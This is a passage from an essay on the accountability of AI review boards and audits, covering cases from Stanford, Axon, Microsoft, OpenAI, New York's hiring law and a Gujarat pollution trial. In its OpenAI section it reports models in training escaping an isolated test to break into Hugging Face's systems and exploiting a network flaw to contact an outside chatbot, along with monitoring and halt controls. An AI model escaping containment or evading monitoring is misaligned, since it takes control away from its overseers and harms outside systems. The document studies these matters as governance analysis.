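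Four interviewees worked at organisations where one person had the power to approve algorithms. They valued the speed and the clear line of responsibility. But interviewees also worried that such a person might know too little, have too much work or have a conflict of interest, and preferred a group with varied expertise. A company can have both an approver and a board, as three of those four organisations did. A board that questions a named officer before she decides would still leave one person accountable.

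Hardly anyone could define success for a review board. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, and one finance firm used the absence of public failures as its measure. These measures are poor because a board that catches more mistakes this year may have improved, or the teams it reviews may have become careless, and a firm without a scandal may only have been lucky.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. They base this on the opinions of practitioners, usually one per organisation, who were chosen because they were likely to be active in responsible AI. The interviews are a good guide to how boards differ, but nobody measured whether projects that went through a board did less harm.

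### Stanford's panel

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review comes closer to measuring results. It is a university panel, but it has a power that many company boards lack, because researchers cannot receive certain AI grants until they have completed its review. With each application, they must submit a statement of the project's risks to society and how they will address them. Plans for addressing the risks became a requirement after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

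At least two panel members read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then either clears a project or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend that the programme deny funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported all of them. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and three of the small ones had to respond more than once.

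Bernstein and colleagues describe what some of these exchanges achieved. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel also worried that a tutor trained to keep students enrolled might concentrate on those easiest to keep, and the team agreed to work with experts in educational equity. Another team was developing a sensor that measures stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. The team promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in its papers. That is a much weaker commitment, since it would not restrain an employer who bought the technology.

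The leaders of 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of those who replied, 58 per cent thought that the panel had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through the process again. Even if the panel had no influence on the other 12 projects, the share would be about 38 per cent, which is substantial for a process that usually ended after one round. But these are the researchers' own impressions, there was no comparison group, and a few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

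The panel's timing probably helped. Some AI conferences also review ethics, but only when researchers submit a finished paper. By then the researchers have chosen their data and built the system, so they can add a warning more easily than they can change the design. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, conditionally accepted several papers in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds, and that the chairs of another, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. The 2026 paper follows papers across resubmissions, whereas it says earlier studies looked at one round of reviews at a time and did not consider whether the reviews shaped research. A company could study its own reviews in the same way if it kept successive versions of its projects.

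### Google, Axon and Meta

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later. Employees had petitioned against one of its eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. The case shows that a company can choose members badly, but because the council never reviewed anything, it doesn't show whether such a council could have reduced risk. Google had planned four meetings a year, which would have left little time for individual products.

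Axon's board lasted longer and had some success. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced, without consulting the board, that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and within days Axon paused the project.

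The Axon case is evidence for both sides. The board could not stop the announcement, and the company ignored it when the stakes were highest. But its members were outsiders with reputations of their own, and when they objected publicly, Axon had to explain itself to people who could embarrass it. Employees on an internal board would risk their jobs by speaking out in the same way. Board members can also use resignation as leverage only once. Schuett and colleagues note that the council Axon set up later in 2022 gives feedback on a limited number of products.

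Meta, by contrast, moved towards having fewer people review its products. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. According to NPR, however, the documents showed that the company was also considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

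Quick approval of minor changes is reasonable, and the finance firm in Hadley's study did much the same, but an automated review depends on the team's own answers. The lender's data team did not know that its shortcut would hurt anyone, so it would have answered every question honestly and received approval. Human reviewers might have missed the problem too, but they could have asked a question that was not on the form. To keep the review process from becoming an accountability sink, a company that automates reviews should have people repeat a random sample of them and should name someone to answer for wrong approvals.

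### How AI developers review their own models

Microsoft has an advisory committee, called Aether, and a central office that examines sensitive projects. According to its published reports, staff must refer a project to this office if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI for the most capable models. In 2022 it nevertheless tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users before this board had reviewed the test. In 2024 Microsoft first denied this to The New York Times, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the test later. Teams can break a rule that they must consult a board more easily than they can bypass software that blocks a model's release until the board approves it.

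In 2025, Google DeepMind described two councils. One, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. The other, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with the extreme risks of very capable systems. According to Schuett and colleagues, an earlier committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. Google DeepMind's latest safety framework no longer names such bodies.

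Anthropic has relied more on named officers. Under its May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision using staff reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the policy gave no separate committee a veto. They then had to share the decision with the directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

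OpenAI has published the most about its reviews. Its Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as drawn from several parts of the company, reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then estimates the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release the model. They may reject the advice. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, is above those leaders and can delay a release.

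In November 2026 OpenAI extended these reviews to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers must assess its safeguards as well as the model. The new rules followed an incident in July, when a research model escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

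Reviewing a model before staff use it is an improvement, because internal use can itself be dangerous. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model that staff are using can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It adds further tests before public release, and outside organisations also test the most capable models.

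The same summary describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A board cannot meet in that time, so it has to decide in advance who may stop a run without asking anyone. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

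The rules still leave room for discretion. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, so it is unclear which ones it must check. It also settles staff disagreements about whether to make an incident public. The directors' committee would be a better judge of these, because the group may have recommended the release that led to the incident and would then be deciding whether the public hears about its own mistake.

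A committee of directors depends on what executives tell it. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the non-profit in charge of safety decisions, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the non-profit may lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly. The group criticises OpenAI and admits that much of the relevant information is not public. Still, part-time directors without their own staff would struggle to dispute a technical report from the people who want to release the model.

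A board can also faithfully apply a bad standard. In August 2026, OpenAI considered its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Board members who followed that framework exactly could still have approved a dangerous model.

### Cover or quiet influence?

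Critics charge that review boards shield companies from blame. After a harm, executives can point out that the board approved the system, which spreads the blame over more people. Staff may also stop thinking about a risk once they assume that somebody else has dealt with it. Defenders reply that boards do most of their work by getting teams to change a design or drop a bad idea before anyone outside the company hears of it.

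The number of rejections cannot settle this. Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals, which is what one would expect from a rubber stamp, but also from a panel that got researchers to fix their projects. The written exchanges make the second explanation more plausible for the AI tutors than for the stress sensor. Most companies keep such exchanges private, if they keep them at all. To judge a board, a forum would need:

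- the project as the team first submitted it and as it was at launch, with the questions the board asked in between
- every condition, with its owner, its deadline and evidence that the owner met it
- each decision to overrule the board, with the name of the person who made it and the reasons
- a list of launches that did not go through the board
- later complaints and incidents, matched to the original review

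The board would deserve some credit if the lender's first submission contained the crude employment coding, the launched version did not, and the minutes recorded a member's question about it. The critics would probably be right if the board mostly required more paperwork and no launch date ever moved. Even good records don't show what a team would have done without the board. A company with more projects than reviewers could find out by randomly assigning medium-risk projects to early or late review and comparing the faults that testers find.

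Some developers have started to record more of what a forum would need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. At the lender, one such condition might be refusals rising above a certain rate, so staff would know when to bring the model back to the board. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documents before continuing certain large training runs. It described full safety cases, which are complete arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as an aspiration for now.

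Outsiders benefit only if they can see the records. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some on loss of control. Companies have good reasons to keep some files private, since these may describe security flaws, and board members may speak less frankly if they expect their words to become public. A company could instead publish how many projects its board reviewed, how many conditions teams failed to meet and how often executives overruled the board, and let an independent examiner check those figures against a sample of the files.

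## Do audits make organisations answer for their AI systems?

An audit is a systematic check of an organisation's work against stated criteria, as when an examiner checks a review board's published figures against a sample of its files. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote a software-engineering standard under which an audit must also be independent, and can cover the process of making a product as well as the product. An audit's value depends on its criteria, the evidence the auditor saw, who the auditor was and who received the findings.

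At the lender, the criterion might be that the model must not refuse reliable borrowers because they took parental leave. The evidence could include loan records, the model itself and interviews with the data team. The auditor could be an employee from another department (an internal audit) or an outside firm (an external audit). Bovens counts auditors among an organisation's forums, but a hired auditor often cannot impose consequences and mainly supplies facts to another forum. If the report goes only to the lender's directors, they can question the head of lending about it, but the refused applicants cannot.

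Testing is narrower than auditing. When the developer's tester finds that refusals have doubled, she has not compared that result with a standard or asked who approved the change. Certification is a declaration that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually for a fixed period. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by showing that it has the required procedures, but this does not establish that any particular model is safe.

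Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance", which they borrow from accounting. They use "audit" to mean checking a system's results for violations after launch. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and is meant to help them improve it. Other researchers use "audit" for both.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a five-stage internal audit that takes place before launch. It checks a system against the company's own published AI principles. They describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and intend it to slow developers down.

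| Stage | Main documents | What it might reveal at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | People returning from leave could lose access to loans |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; report on interviews with them | The data team took a shortcut |
| Collecting documents | Checklist; descriptions of the data and the model | Nobody recorded why all employment gaps have the same code |
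| Testing | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity | The model refuses reliable borrowers who have been ill or on leave |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; repair plan; file of the project's history; summary report | The data team must recode the gaps before launch |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the scoping stage with two invented client projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The photo booth might exclude some people, such as autistic people who express emotion differently, although it seems harmless until the auditors ask about this. The screening tool is plainly dangerous, because a missed case could leave a child injured or dead and a false alarm could break up a family.

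During mapping, the auditors record who contributed what, so that a later investigator knows whom to contact. They interview these people, because decisions that seemed sensible to those who made them can cause problems in combination. They also start a list of the ways the system could fail, a method that aerospace engineers use.

The auditors then check whether the product team has written the required documents, including a "datasheet" on where the data came from and a "model card" on what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it. A late document is better than none, but a data team explaining a shortcut months later might justify it instead of recording why they took it.

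In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, concentrating on the failures they listed earlier. They then compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training pictures, and the company might cancel the screening tool. The project file, an idea from the medical-device industry, should let someone later reconstruct the important decisions.

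The procedure does not define acceptable performance, such as how close a model's error rates for different groups must be. Raji and colleagues leave that to future standards. They demonstrate the procedure only on invented projects, so they provide no evidence that it prevents harm. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team and lost their jobs within about a year of its publication, after a dispute that began over a separate, critical research paper.

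Internal audit is meant to be the third line of defence, but AI developers have published little about it. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks and gave seven of them 0 per cent for involving internal auditors.

### Naming companies in public

Outsiders can audit a product without the company's permission if they can buy or use it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), one of the three, Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii, misclassified 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

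Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, although no regulator had told them to. Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison because nobody had measured their earlier error rates, so they may have been improving too. Still, publicity is the most plausible explanation for such large and rapid changes at the three audited companies.

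A later test suggests that companies mostly fix what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested companies' software on several tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. Some of the same researchers had already publicly audited Microsoft's and Amazon's software. On guessing gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which had not been publicly audited in this way. But on guessing age, the gap was about 29 points for Microsoft and Amazon and 11 for Clarifai, so the results do not show that audited companies are fairer in general.

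These audits led companies to repair their products but did little to make them account for their decisions. Nobody at Microsoft or IBM had to explain to a forum why the company had sold software that so often misclassified darker-skinned women, or who had decided that the original tests were good enough.

### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first place to make such audits compulsory for commercial software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates that a tool is being used.

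The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and keep using the tool, unless other laws against discrimination forbid it.

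For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if its output is decisive, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether this is so. One employer could therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have published one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

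An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it, since rejected candidates could use it in a lawsuit. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Some auditors used made-up test data, including random scores, which could not show how the tool treated real candidates. Others pooled data from several employers, as the law allows, so a reader could not tell how any one employer used the tool. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of any change.

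Missing data was the most widespread problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some candidates. If the tool in the earlier example had also rejected 40 candidates who had not stated their sex, and all of them were women, it would have selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption, compared with 28 per cent if the unknown candidates resembled the known ones.

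Some of these faults come from the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file audits with the regulator in a standard format, and that the regulator keep all of them, including old ones, on a public website.

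### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

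The department mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and did not consistently use the technical help available from another city office. Few candidates would have complained even if the hotline had worked perfectly, because rejected candidates seldom know that a tool was involved and cannot see how it treated everyone else.

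The Comptroller's review was itself an external audit, and it produced more accountability than most of the audits it discussed. The reviewers could examine the department's procedures and judged them in public, and the department had to respond. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more demonstrations of the tools.

From October 2027, a Connecticut law will require employers to tell people about such tools and the data they use, but it will not require bias audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers will still have some reason to test. Notices are cheap and easy to check, but candidates must still detect any discrimination themselves.

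The EU's Digital Services Act has stronger rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an annual independent audit that covers, among other things, how it manages the risks of its recommendation algorithms. The auditor cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, or have sold the platform related services in the previous year. Unless the auditor's opinion is entirely positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. It must later publish both the audit and its reply.

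This obliges the platform to answer the auditor, which the New York law does not require of employers. The European Commission can also fine platforms, although the audits have not necessarily prompted it to act. It fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audits appeared. The platforms also still choose and pay their auditors.

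### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay an outside firm for an annual environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants.

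About half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians visited some of the plants without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had the measurements repeated, they found that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator usually reserved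 its severe penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear.

The trial changed several things together, so the separate effects of random assignment, the fee and the repeated measurements are unknown. Its lessons may also apply only partly to AI. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring how well a company manages catastrophic risks. The comparison is close for simpler audits, such as those of hiring tools, because an inspector can recalculate a tool's selection rates from the same data. The Comptroller's second look at 32 audits in New York served much the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

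A regulator could use the same arrangement for lenders by charging each of them a fee, assigning auditors at random and rechecking a sample of the audits. Lenders would probably object that an auditor chosen this way might not understand their systems, but the regulator could choose at random from a list of qualified firms.

### Auditing the leading developers

The companies that build the most capable models have so far mostly decided for themselves how much outsiders may see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers, worked under confidential contracts and examined a system only once, although developers frequently updated it afterwards. Developers' reports did not always name the evaluators. Few evaluators examined how a company makes decisions about safety.

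Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including its use of models that it has not released. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

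- At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible, they would check progressively more for themselves, until they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

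The levels should help readers avoid a mistake common in finance, where the public often believes that an audit guarantees there was no fraud. They would also make it harder for a developer to present a brief test of one model as an examination of the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors protect their independence by disclosing their financial ties and waiting before they move to or from a job in the industry. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, and the government would have to approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, and cite as warnings Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to stop. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate,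 certify or insure AI, which would gain from more auditing. That is a reason to want the overseers to come from outside such organisations, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

A few developers have let outsiders review their reasoning as well as their models. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work, along with a review by METR, which agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level-1 audits. OpenAI had outsiders review its safety work on a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's systems. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, but it may soften its criticism if it expects the same treatment in return.

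Outside review can be useful even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents while its staff were collecting material for METR. But Anthropic could have declined the review, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has to consider whether a harsh report will end that access.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet about their quality. New York's experience suggests that someone will need to check the auditors' work from the first year, and that a regulator should not wait for complaints, because the public cannot see inside the companies.

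A yearly audit may also go out of date quickly, since developers can release several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt a new review, and software would monitor the parts of a system that change fastest.

### Can a harmful system pass?

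An honest auditor can still miss the harm if the audit's criteria are too narrow. Suppose the lender commissioned a New York-style audit of its loan model, covering 25,000 men and 25,000 women. The model approves 80 per cent of the men. It would have approved 80 per cent of the women too, but it wrongly refuses 288 reliable borrowers among them because they had been ill or on parental leave. It therefore approves 78.8 per cent of the women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is about 0.99, so the lender would pass easily.

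Broader criteria would help, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend testing for bias against more groups. But no list will include every group that a careless decision might hurt. Auditors also need freedom to look for problems nobody anticipated, as security experts do when a company pays them to break into its network. Interviews also help auditors find such problems. Asking the data team how it had coded employment gaps would have revealed more than calculating more ratios by sex.

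Auditors may lack the access to do this. In New York, the employer must commission the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. Developers also have legitimate secrets, some of which would help criminals. But companies already show confidential accounts to financial auditors, and a developer could let a few auditors read sensitive files on its premises. Kim and colleagues propose a grading scale whose lowest grade is "inadequate access", so a company that refuses to cooperate cannot avoid a bad result. If the lender has enough bargaining power, it could include a right to audit in its contract with the developer.

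A more fundamental criticism is that audits can become rituals. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. The organisation then learns to produce whatever auditors can easily inspect, and the public is reassured without good reason. Random scores in a hiring audit fit this description well, as would an audit against a safety framework in which the developer promises only that it "may consider" pausing.

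Gujarat's old audits were close to a ritual too, but the reformed ones led factories to pollute less. Power's criticism therefore seems true of many audits but not all. An audit is most likely to become a ritual when nobody repeats the auditor's measurements and a bad result has no consequences for the organisation, and a regulator can change both conditions.

### The fault or the person?

The audits of face analysis found a fault but did not identify who was responsible, because the auditors could see only the software's output. New York's hiring audits are limited in the same way, since selection rates don't show who chose the tool or ignored a warning about it. Such audits may tell a company enough to repair its product, but a forum that wants to know why the company released it would need to investigate further.

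An auditor with access to records and staff can go further. Raji and colleagues' map of the people involved is meant to record what each person contributed, and Kim and colleagues start by naming the people in each role. Their framework lists affected communities among those to consult, but none of the 11 people they interviewed in their two trials came from those communities. At the lender, such an audit might identify the head of lending and the data team without hearing from a refused applicant.

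Six outside experts also commented on the framework. Their comments are useful for finding gaps in it but do not show that organisations improve after using it. Kim and colleagues say that showing this would take a long-term randomised study, which nobody has yet carried out.

An auditor can identify who made a decision without establishing that the person deserves blame. For example, an auditor may find that a risk analyst approved a model without separate results for people with employment gaps, but may not be able to tell whether this was careless. If auditors did assign blame, they would need to give the analyst a chance to defend herself, and her colleagues would probably become less frank in interviews.

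The lender could have its auditors report which role carried each duty, whether the person in that role met it, and who must now repair the fault. The auditors would keep the names and evidence on file for the board or a regulator. An applicant who read the public version would learn that the coding was wrong and that the head of lending had to correct it by a certain date. If the regulator wanted to know whether anyone should be punished for the shortcut, it could use those records to question the data team.
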